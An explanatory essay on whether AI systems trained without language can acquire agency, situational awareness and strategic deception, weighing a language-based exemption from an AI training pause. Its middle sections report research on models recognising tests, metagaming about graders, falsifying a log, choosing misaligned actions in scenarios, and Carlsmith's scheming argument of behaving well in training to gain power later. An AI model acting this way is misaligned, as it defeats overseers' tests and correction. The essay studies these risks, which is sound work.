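# Whether AI models without natural language can develop agency, situational awareness or strategic deception

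## Why language is thought to matter for loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system that acts against their intentions. Several groups want governments to pause the training of the most capable AI models, and their main reason is usually to prevent loss of control. They mostly have in mind large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of human writing.

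Many AI systems, however, do not use natural language at all. Chess and Go programs learn from positions and results, weather models from atmospheric measurements, and biological design models from protein and gene sequences. Some sellers set prices with programs that learn from sales figures. Several of these systems are extremely capable within their field, and halting work on them would mean losing real benefits, in medicine for example. Anyone drafting a pause therefore has to decide whether it should cover them.

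According to one argument, agency, situational awareness and strategic deception depend on knowledge of the world and of oneself, which models pick up from human language. A model that has never learned from language would therefore lack something it needs to escape control. This reasoning can be called "the argument from language".

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

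1. A pause on frontier AI training aims mainly to prevent loss of control.
2. An AI system can bring about loss of control only if it has agency, situational awareness and the ability to deceive its overseers, meaning the people or processes that train, test and supervise it.
3. Situational awareness and the deception of overseers both require knowledge about people, about institutions such as companies and laboratories, and about the system itself.
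4. AI models get that knowledge from human language.
5. Therefore a pause can exempt models without language.

The claim about the purpose of a pause is mostly right. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, and they describe the halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. But they also expect a halt to reduce mass unemployment, geopolitical instability and the misuse of powerful AI by people, and an exemption based only on loss of control does not address those problems. A model that designs proteins could help somebody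 make a pathogen without any aims of its own, which is roughly why a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The list of properties required for loss of control is easier to dispute. A computer worm has no beliefs about anybody, yet it copies itself and administrators can struggle for years to get rid of it. A defender of the argument can reply that people eventually contain worms because worms do not anticipate countermeasures, and that a lasting loss of control requires an adversary that does. This reply seems sound for the scenarios that motivate a pause, but it makes the premise a judgement about the most likely route to disaster, although its wording suggests a necessary truth.

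Agency is one of the required properties, but it is deliberately left out of the step about knowledge, because people can make the argument and still accept that a chess program pursues a goal. The reasons that Scher and colleagues give for worrying about AI goals would apply to any large neural network, with or without language. An automatic training process sets billions or trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can read off from them why a system made a particular choice or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. The argument therefore has to rest on situational awareness and deception, and it could succeed there even if goal-directed behaviour turned out to be common among systems without language.

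The claim that knowledge comes from language has strong intuitive appeal. Language models learn from text that includes news about AI companies, research papers on how laboratories train and test their models, forum arguments over when to shut a system down, and a good deal of fiction about machines that hide their intentions. Experiments suggest that the models do learn facts about themselves from such material. A Go program, by contrast, learns from board positions, which give no hint that a company owns the computer. But the claim also assumes that other possible sources of this knowledge, such as long interaction with people or with the training process itself, are too poor to matter, and the richness of text does not establish that.

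The argument that language matters for loss of control has two versions. The strong version is that no system could, even in principle, acquire situational awareness or deceive an overseer without language. The practical version is only that systems built without language lack these capabilities today and will continue to lack them in the near future.

The strong and practical versions need different evidence. One clear counterexample would refute the strong version, and it could come from an animal, since an animal that misleads an onlooker does so without grammar or vocabulary. The practical version can survive a counterexample that a researcher produced under contrived conditions, but a change in how people build AI could undermine it. If developers began training general-purpose agents for years inside rich simulated worlds, the record of today's chess programs would be weak evidence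 about those agents.

The strong version would justify a permanent exemption, while the practical version justifies one with a review date. The difference matters because Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades, which is longer than a claim about "the near future" can cover.

### Language in the training data and language as output

The argument concerns what a model has learned, so it depends on the model's training data. Regulators often look at output instead, because anyone can observe it, but a model can learn from language without producing any. A robot controller built on a language model may output only motor commands, but it still retains whatever it learned from text. An image generator writes no prose but has learned from millions of captions. In this argument, therefore, a non-language model is one whose training data contain no natural language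 and which neither reads nor writes it.

Some models are hard to classify as language or non-language models. Computer code is a formal language, but programmers fill it with comments and variable names in English, so a model trained on ordinary code has also been trained on a lot of natural language. Protein language models count as non-language models. They use much the same mathematics as a chatbot to predict the next element in a sequence, but the elements are amino acids, and the word "language" in their name is a metaphor. Records of games between human experts contain no words, but they do hold traces of how people behave. A program that learns from them is a non-language model with human data, and should be distinguished from a program that has learned only by playing against itself.

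Language can also influence a system indirectly. A developer can start from a language model's weights and train it further on other data, or use a language model to grade a second system's behaviour, so human concepts shape the grades that the second system learns from. An exemption based only on the final training dataset would not account for either route.

### Agency, situational awareness and deception

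Agency means choosing actions for their expected effects on a goal, and changing the actions when those expected effects change. A commuter who takes another road after hearing that the bridge is closed shows agency, while a wind-up toy that keeps walking into a wall does not.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, also defines an agent as a system that, like the commuter, would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse can go left or right across a floor that may be icy, with cheese probably on one side. The causal diagram for this example has two layers. The lower layer contains the events, which are the direction the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer contains the mechanism that governs each event, such as how slippery the floor is, where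 the cheese tends to be, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. To test for agency, one changes another mechanism and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. If moving the cheese changes which way the mouse would go, its rule responds to consequences.

This test is behavioural and does not require consciousness, understanding or language. It does not specify exactly when the system has to adapt. Many game-playing programs adapt only during training, and if the goal is moved afterwards, they may still go to its old location. Others can work out a new route while they are running. This ability to replan is more troubling for loss of control, because a system that has it can get around an obstacle set by its overseers without being retrained.

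Most non-language agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often many millions of times. This produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns the agent's observations into actions. In self-play, the program improves by playing against copies of itself, so it needs no human opponents or game records.

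Some agents also have a world model, an internal representation that lets them predict the results of their actions. A chess program with a world model can run through a sequence of moves before making one. Any part of the world model that represents the system itself is called a self-model. A walking robot, for example, may have a self-model that includes the length of its legs. The argument from language is largely about whether a self-model could ever grow to include the fact that somebody trained the robot and might switch it off.

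Such knowledge is called situational awareness. A system has it when it knows that it is an AI model, knows how people train, test and deploy it, and acts on this knowledge. A waiter who learns that the owner has sent a friend to report on the service can serve that friend well and neglect everyone else. Similarly, an AI system that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. This worries people who test AI systems, because a test shows how a system will behave in ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both.

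It is easy to overestimate what a system understands from how it behaves during tests. If every test took place in a room with blue walls, a program could learn to behave differently there without having any notion of a test, an overseer or itself. Its behaviour would look like the waiter's. But if the testers repainted the room, the program would have no cue left, whereas the waiter would look for other signs of the owner's friend.

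Deception has competing definitions, and how many systems count as deceptive depends on which one is used. The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in others to reach some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires only a regular pattern of behaviour, whether or not the system literally has beliefs or goals.

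*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a deceiver must intentionally cause somebody to believe a falsehood that the deceiver does not itself believe. The paper defines intention in terms of behaviour, so identifying it does not require looking inside the machine's mind. Roughly, an agent intended an effect if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that effect been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a car dealer winds back an odometer, but would have left it alone if the buyer were already convinced that the car had low mileage. The dealer intended to create that false belief, so the act counts as deception under this definition.

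A news app's algorithm might learn that misleading headlines attract clicks. This looks like deception under Park and colleagues' broader definition, because readers regularly end up with false beliefs and the app gains by it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it also depends on why the algorithm chooses those headlines. Perhaps it promotes certain words because clicks follow them, and readers' beliefs play no part in the selection. The stricter definition is more useful for studying loss of control, since an overseer has most to fear from a system that chooses actions because they will mislead the overseer. Strategic deception here therefore means causing a false belief in another because that belief serves one's goal.

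It also matters who is deceived. A poker program that bluffs misleads an opponent within the rules of the game, and it needs only information about cards and bets to do so. To deliberately mislead an overseer, a system needs a world model that represents the overseer. Bluffing programs therefore show that deception is possible without language, but not that deceiving overseers is.

### Where existing rules draw the line

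Exempting non-language models from a pause would create a legal boundary, and there are a few others to compare it with. Most are based on training compute, the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times that much. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report the run in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

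These limits do not depend on language or any other type of data, either in the definitions or in the articles on training and restricted research. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", so a Go program trained without any text falls under the same ceiling as a chatbot. The notes on the definitions mention large language models, but state that the treaty must reach beyond them. If it covered only today's methods, researchers might switch to new ones outside its wording and continue towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task.

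That worry is serious, and it applies directly to a language exemption. The practical version of the argument rests on what non-language systems are like now, when few developers have a reason to make them general. Exempting them from a pause would give developers a very good reason to do so, which could undermine the evidence for the exemption.

Scher and colleagues do allow exceptions based on purpose. The technical body that runs the treaty could authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These carve-outs could allow supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or a presumption of approval for smaller ones. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. Under a separate article, research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and task-specific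 robotics, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the permitted special runs more narrowly, as for "narrow safety or medical purposes".

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated and apparently earlier variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires a two-thirds majority of a fifteen-member council to approve the same kinds of carve-out. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on that council. The variant has the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling and uses the same wording to count self-play. Under either procedure, a developer of non-language models would have to argue that the particular activity is safe. The absence of language could be evidence of safety, but it would not entitle the developer to a carve-out.

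Whether a training dataset contains natural language might be rather good evidence about the risk of loss of control, because inspectors could check it. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but use compute instead because nobody can predict this reliably before training. Like compute, the contents of a dataset can be known in advance. Developers of monitored runs would already have to hand over their training code and give inspectors access to the data, and searching the data for natural language is much easier than forecasting whether a model will become deceptive.

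The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, and the European Commission uses language as one marker of such models. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. In July 2026, a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gave the current test as 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, images or audio.

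The Commission's stated reason is that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. According to the guidelines, "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Like the argument from language, this reasoning treats language as a carrier of knowledge. But the Commission's concern in this passage is the breadth of tasks a model can do, and its reasoning does not rely on self-knowledge or deception. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the guidelines as official support for the view that models without language cannot escape control.

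The breadth of a model's abilities also overrides the presumption, in both directions. The European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule" in its published answers to common questions. One example in the guidelines is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, which is out of scope even though it produces text, because transcription is all it can do well. A chess, video-game or weather model of the same size is also out of scope, because it neither generates language nor handles a wide range of tasks. Conversely, a model that generates no language can be in scope if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 FLOP, apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a chess program of any size.

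Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a rival criterion in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the danger in systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without close human direction), generality (breadth of competence) and intelligence (how well the system performs). He therefore reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". Systems that combine all three properties would face the heaviest obligations, and those strong in only one or two would face lighter ones, regardless of how they acquired their abilities.

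Applied to four hypothetical systems, each trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the criteria give these results:

| System | Argument from language | European Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | No ground for exemption, since it learned from language | Out of scope: too narrow | Outside the danger zone: neither autonomous nor general |
| Chess program trained by self-play | Exempt | Out of scope: no language, and too narrow | Outside the danger zone: not general |
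| Robot controller built on a language model | No ground for exemption | Presumption does not apply; in scope if it is general | Depends on its autonomy and breadth |
| Agent trained in many simulated worlds, without language | Exempt | Presumption does not apply; in scope if it is general | Inside if it is also highly capable |

All three tests agree about the chess program, and most existing non-language systems are similarly narrow. They disagree about the agent trained in many simulated worlds. The Commission and Aguirre would both judge it by what it can do, while the argument from language would exempt it because it was never trained on text. For such a system, Aguirre's test seems safer than the argument from language, but it is harder to apply because it requires measuring autonomy and generality, which may only be possible after the training that a pause was supposed to prevent.

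No rule can settle whether the exemption for that agent would be a mistake, because the answer depends on what systems without language have actually done. Reports of goal-seeking, bluffing or test-dependent behaviour in such systems are easy to over-interpret. Three questions help in judging each case. The first is which property appeared, since situational awareness would undermine the argument but agency alone does not. The second is whether the behaviour was directed at an opponent inside a game or an overseer outside it. The third is what knowledge the behaviour required, and whether the system could have got it from anything other than human language.

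## How text teaches language models what they are

The best evidence for the argument from language comes from language models. A chatbot can say that it is an AI model and explain how companies train such models, and it sometimes remarks that a conversation looks like a test. If researchers can trace this knowledge to text, it is more plausible that a model trained without text would lack it.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, stress that situational awareness requires a model to apply what it knows about AI models to itself. Philosophers call this self-locating knowledge. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt has to take medicine every day. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

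### Training data, fine-tuning and the prompt

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word. Learning how safety tests work helps a model predict the next word of a paper about them, so training favours that knowledge. By the end of pretraining, the model may have learned a great deal about language models in general. But little in pretraining teaches it that it is one, because the "I" in its training documents usually refers to a person.

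Fine-tuning on example dialogues teaches a language model to speak as an AI. Developers write or select conversations in which an assistant answers questions well, sometimes calling itself an AI, and train the model to continue them in the same way. For *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, by counting such phrases in their training texts and testing the models at 66 points during pretraining. The stock sentence in which a chatbot denies being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning dialogues. To illustrate the difference in scale, she compares 0.6 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of dialogue with 4 trillion in pretraining. This small amount of dialogue was enough to make the models speak as an AI by default.

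The prompt then activates the role. Chat software surrounds each message with hidden markers that show whose turn it is, and companies often add instructions that give the model a name and a task. When Šekrst left out the markers, the fine-tuned models largely reverted to their behavior before fine-tuning. Rewording her questions never had as large an effect. One fine-tuned model, asked to write its own diary, described an ordinary human day, so its identity as an AI was evidently shallow. Her models had at most 1.4 billion weights, though, and she does not claim that today's leading chatbots would do the same.

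Pretraining documents, example dialogues and prompts all consist mostly of natural language, so on this account models learn what they are entirely through text. Measurements of models' internal activity support the same order of events. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity to get a single direction. They then checked whether this direction could distinguish genuine user messages from the questions in a standard test of honesty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all six models scored above 0.7 at their best layer. In the Olmo 3 models, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training,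 the separation was already present after pretraining, became clearly stronger with fine-tuning on dialogues, and then remained stable.

Some of that separation may come from style. Test questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, while real users make typos and send half-finished requests, so a model could tell the two apart without understanding what a test is for. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions separated them less well, but this doesn't rule out style, because a random direction wouldn't pick up style either. The result is good evidence that a model learns to tell tests from chats during pretraining, but weaker evidence that it understands the difference.

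### Learning a role from a description

Facts about AI are of little use to a model unless it can act on them without being reminded of them. Berglund and colleagues tested this ability by inventing seven chatbots with peculiar habits. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its dialling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on descriptions of these habits but not on examples of them. Then they gave it a question to answer as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German.

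After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 got at most 6% of answers right, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 differently worded versions, the score rose to 17%. Larger models did better than smaller ones. In a harder variant, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that the company made Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best score in this variant was 9%.

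These are low scores on toy tasks, and since the chatbots were fictitious, the models learned nothing true about themselves. The experiment matters because a third-person description, the only clue to what a chatbot did, changed how the model behaved in that chatbot's role. A model would need to do something similar to learn about a safety test from a research paper and recognise the test later.

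Writing about AI is also full of errors and fiction, but language models can learn which sources are more reliable. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and the training data showed which outlet was right about 40 of them. For the remaining 20, GPT-3 repeated the more reliable outlet's description 92% of the time, even when that outlet was right in only three cases out of four. The model only had to recall the description, not act on it.

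Later models did much better on direct questions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) asked an early version of GPT-4 about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly. The same questions had given inconclusive results with previous models. Ngo and colleagues expected training to reward such knowledge. For example, an assistant that knows its limits can choose actions it can carry out, and one that knows what people usually want from AI systems can follow their requests better.

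### Adding and removing text about AI

The most direct way to test how text influences a model is to change the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed just over 9% of the pretraining text, including most discussion of AI and of fictional AI villains such as HAL 9000. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

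The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
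|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affects what a model chooses when it plays the part of an AI. The accounts of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, which did not carry over to those scenarios. Some of the difference remained after further training. When both models had received the same fine-tuning and were instructed to behave well, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

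The implications for self-knowledge are less clear. The experiment could not show whether a model trained without AI text would fail to work out what it is, because the prompt had already identified the models as AIs and the questions measured only which action they picked. The filter also left basic facts about AI in the training data. Random choices would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect trouble with the questions rather than a leaning towards misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-way choices are a simple measure. They also lacked the computing power to repeat the runs, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

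A cleaner experiment would use a model that knows a lot about people and nothing about AI, and something close to that exists. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. That text contains plenty about employers, inspectors, liars and trials, but almost nothing about language models. If talkie could not work out what it was, that would suggest that a model needs text about AI, and not just language in general, to do so.

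Levine and colleagues do not report such a test, and talkie's training would need some cleaning up first. The filter missed some later documents, so talkie knows about the United Nations. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's present-day chatbot, to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Even if the training text leaves something out, a model may learn it later. Talkie can write very short Python programs after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. A capable enough model might pick up facts about its own situation in the same way.

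### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train modern chatbots by reinforcement learning as well as on text, for instance by giving them programming problems that a computer can mark. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined how this training affected OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They take the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor it, and that grading or monitoring is not part of the scenario described in the task.

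Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. It also searched more often for a program that might be grading it. Such remarks can make a test worthless. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

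Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in o3's metagaming, which kept rising in one test while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. When the researchers told the model that a high score would block its release, its reasoning about being evaluated increased a lot over the course of training. There was no such increase when they said that a low score would block its release.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems responsible for much of the change in behaviour, but it may not have taught the model what a test is. According to a footnote in the version of the study that OpenAI published, the model's ability to tell records of tests from records of real use, when asked, did not improve significantly over the same stretch of training. The researchers suggest that the model may have become more inclined to use an ability it already had.

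Across five of the tests, the model also used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. A model could hardly learn that name from rewards for solving problems, so the name most likely came from text.

Berglund and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on a small scale, in which text gave a model an idea that trial and error had not reached, and reward then made it a habit. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write film reviews, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 extra points for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models that had previously trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to write in German, and did so 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models that had trained on the same material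 without those descriptions never learned to.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not measure exactly how much each training stage contributed, because they had no version of o3 that had gone through the same reinforcement learning without first learning from text about AI. Based on the evidence, I think text supplied most of the knowledge and reinforcement learning supplied the incentive to use it. That incentive does not depend on language, because any learner that can raise its reward by responding to how it is graded has a reason to do so. The argument that learners without language would not develop strategic deception therefore depends on the claim that they could not find out enough about the grader to deceive whoever set it up.

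### Whether a model has located itself

A model can reason about tests without knowing which facts apply to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes general information, such as how machine learning works, from self-locating information, such as which model this is and which laboratory is training it. He thinks it very plausible that advanced models will absorb huge amounts of general information, but he is less sure about self-locating information. GPT-4's training leads it to state that it is GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, but it may have learned this only as the correct reply to a certain question, as a child can recite a home address without being able to find the house on a map.

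Carlsmith also warns against relying on this doubt. He thinks that if a model uses the statement as coherently and in as many situations as someone who understood it would, we should assume by default that it has something like understanding. In his view, confident claims that language models can learn only shallow patterns have "aged quite poorly".

Self-knowledge is easier to measure if one asks whether a model knows anything about itself that it does not know about AI systems in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) recorded how twelve models acted in nine sets of tests, which covered tendencies such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked the models to predict their own behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they actually did, where 0 means no relation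 and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Leading models from 2026 were no better at picking out their own tendencies.

By this measure, chatbots know a fair amount about how AI assistants behave but very little about how they themselves differ from other assistants. Other results are consistent with this. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. One type of question asks the model whether the question itself is part of a process by which developers oversee it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya link to a transcript in which the model they studied gets this wrong. They also found metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of ordinary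 use. The model did not show awareness that it was in ordinary use in any of the confirmed cases.

A model with so little self-knowledge could still be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that a model might not need to know exactly which one it is. It could conclude that, whichever model it is, it will serve its goals best by performing well in training now and gaining power later. To reach that conclusion, it needs to know in general how people train and release AI systems, and to believe that it is one of them. Text about AI provides plenty of that general knowledge. So the doubt about self-location is a reason to lower estimates of how much language models know about themselves, but it does little to weaken the claim that they learned what they do know from text.

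One of Carlsmith's examples suggests a source of self-knowledge other than text. He imagines a robot butler that needs to know where its body is so that it does not knock over the plants, and what its abilities are so that it can judge which jobs it can do. A robot could learn both by trial and error, but it would not learn from either that somebody had trained it.

### Why the comparison with other systems is lopsided

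Developers also give tools and network access more readily to language models than to other systems. The model that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied could run code during some of its tests, while a Go program can only place stones on a board and has no opportunity to break into a server, whatever it knows. If every AI agent known to have escaped its restrictions were a language model, that would be partly a result of this difference in access, so it would support the argument from language less strongly than it might seem to.

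A defender of the argument can reply that developers give language models this access because the models learned from text how to follow written instructions and software manuals, which makes them worth connecting to a browser. This is a fair point about today's systems and supports the practical version of the argument, but it also means that access could explain some of the difference in behaviour.

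The tests also favour language models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes several ways to check whether a model recognises a test. Researchers can ask it to tell records of tests from records of real use, search its internal activity for a signal, or look in its written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." The first and last of these methods require language. The Situational Awareness Dataset and the scenarios of Tice and colleagues also use questions written in words. A chess program cannot take any of these tests, so its lack of a score does not show that it lacks situational awareness.

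Even a language model's writing can mislead about whether it recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation between the internal signal for a test and what the models wrote about being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no written sign of awareness. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases late in reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model was behaving well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its metagaming.

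The lack of positive results from non-language models is therefore weak evidence that they have no situational awareness. A stronger reason to think they lack it is that their training data contain so little that could teach them about AI, laboratories or tests. Researchers could still search these models for internal signals of situational awareness, since the search does not have to use words. For example, they could record a game-playing program's internal activity during tests and ordinary play, and look for a direction in that activity that separates the two. They would also have to vary the incidental details of the tests, since the program might be reacting to one of those, such as blue walls in the test room.

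## Planning and goals in chess, Sokoban and CoinRun agents

Researchers have looked inside game-playing programs for evidence of planning, though not for signs that the programs can recognize a test. Their findings help settle whether a program trained without language can plan and pursue a goal, and so whether agency needs language.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a neural network and a tree search to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of each game but no human games to learn from.

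The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, written (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, is a list of probabilities showing how promising each legal move looks. The second, v, predicts the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

The tree search then runs simulations, each following a line of moves from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has not tried often. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the new position, and the search averages this value into its estimate for each move in the line. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, then picked a move with a probability proportional to how often the search had tried it.

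In self-play, AlphaZero makes the moves for both sides until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the proportions in which the search tried the moves, and the third keeps the weights small. The search examines later positions, so π is usually a better guide than p, which the network produces without searching. The network gradually learns to produce probabilities closer to π on its own, which gives the next search a better starting point.

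AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing one, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also found the twelve most popular human openings on its own. People learn those openings largely from books and teachers, so at least in chess, a system can gain knowledge through practice that people usually get through language.

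AlphaZero has agency in the sense used here because it picks moves for their expected effect on the result. If someone changed the rules supplied to its search so that a certain move no longer gave checkmate, the search would use the new rules and could pick a different move without retraining.

People wrote AlphaZero's search by hand, so AlphaZero shows that a program without language can plan, but not that training alone can produce planning. This matters for oversight because reading the code lets an inspector find a hand-written search, but not a planning procedure that arose during training.

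### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a freely available chess engine with the same basic design as AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its neural network without the search. The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It might do this by considering future moves, or by applying a huge number of learned rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight.

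To tell the two explanations apart, Jenner and colleagues needed positions where rules of thumb fail. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until two moves later.

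The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing one piece, and chose changes that altered Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activity at a single square, in a single layer, with the activity from the changed position. If Leela's answer became worse, the original activity at that square had carried information Leela needed.

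In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's destination and the square that the researchers had changed, replacing the activity at the most influential other square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

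Two further tests supported this finding. One component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to predict the third move. It predicted the destination correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

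This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but it provides little evidence about ordinary ones because of how the puzzles were selected. Leela's training also favoured look-ahead, because the network learned to reproduce the results of look-ahead searches by an earlier version, although nobody wrote a search procedure into the network itself.

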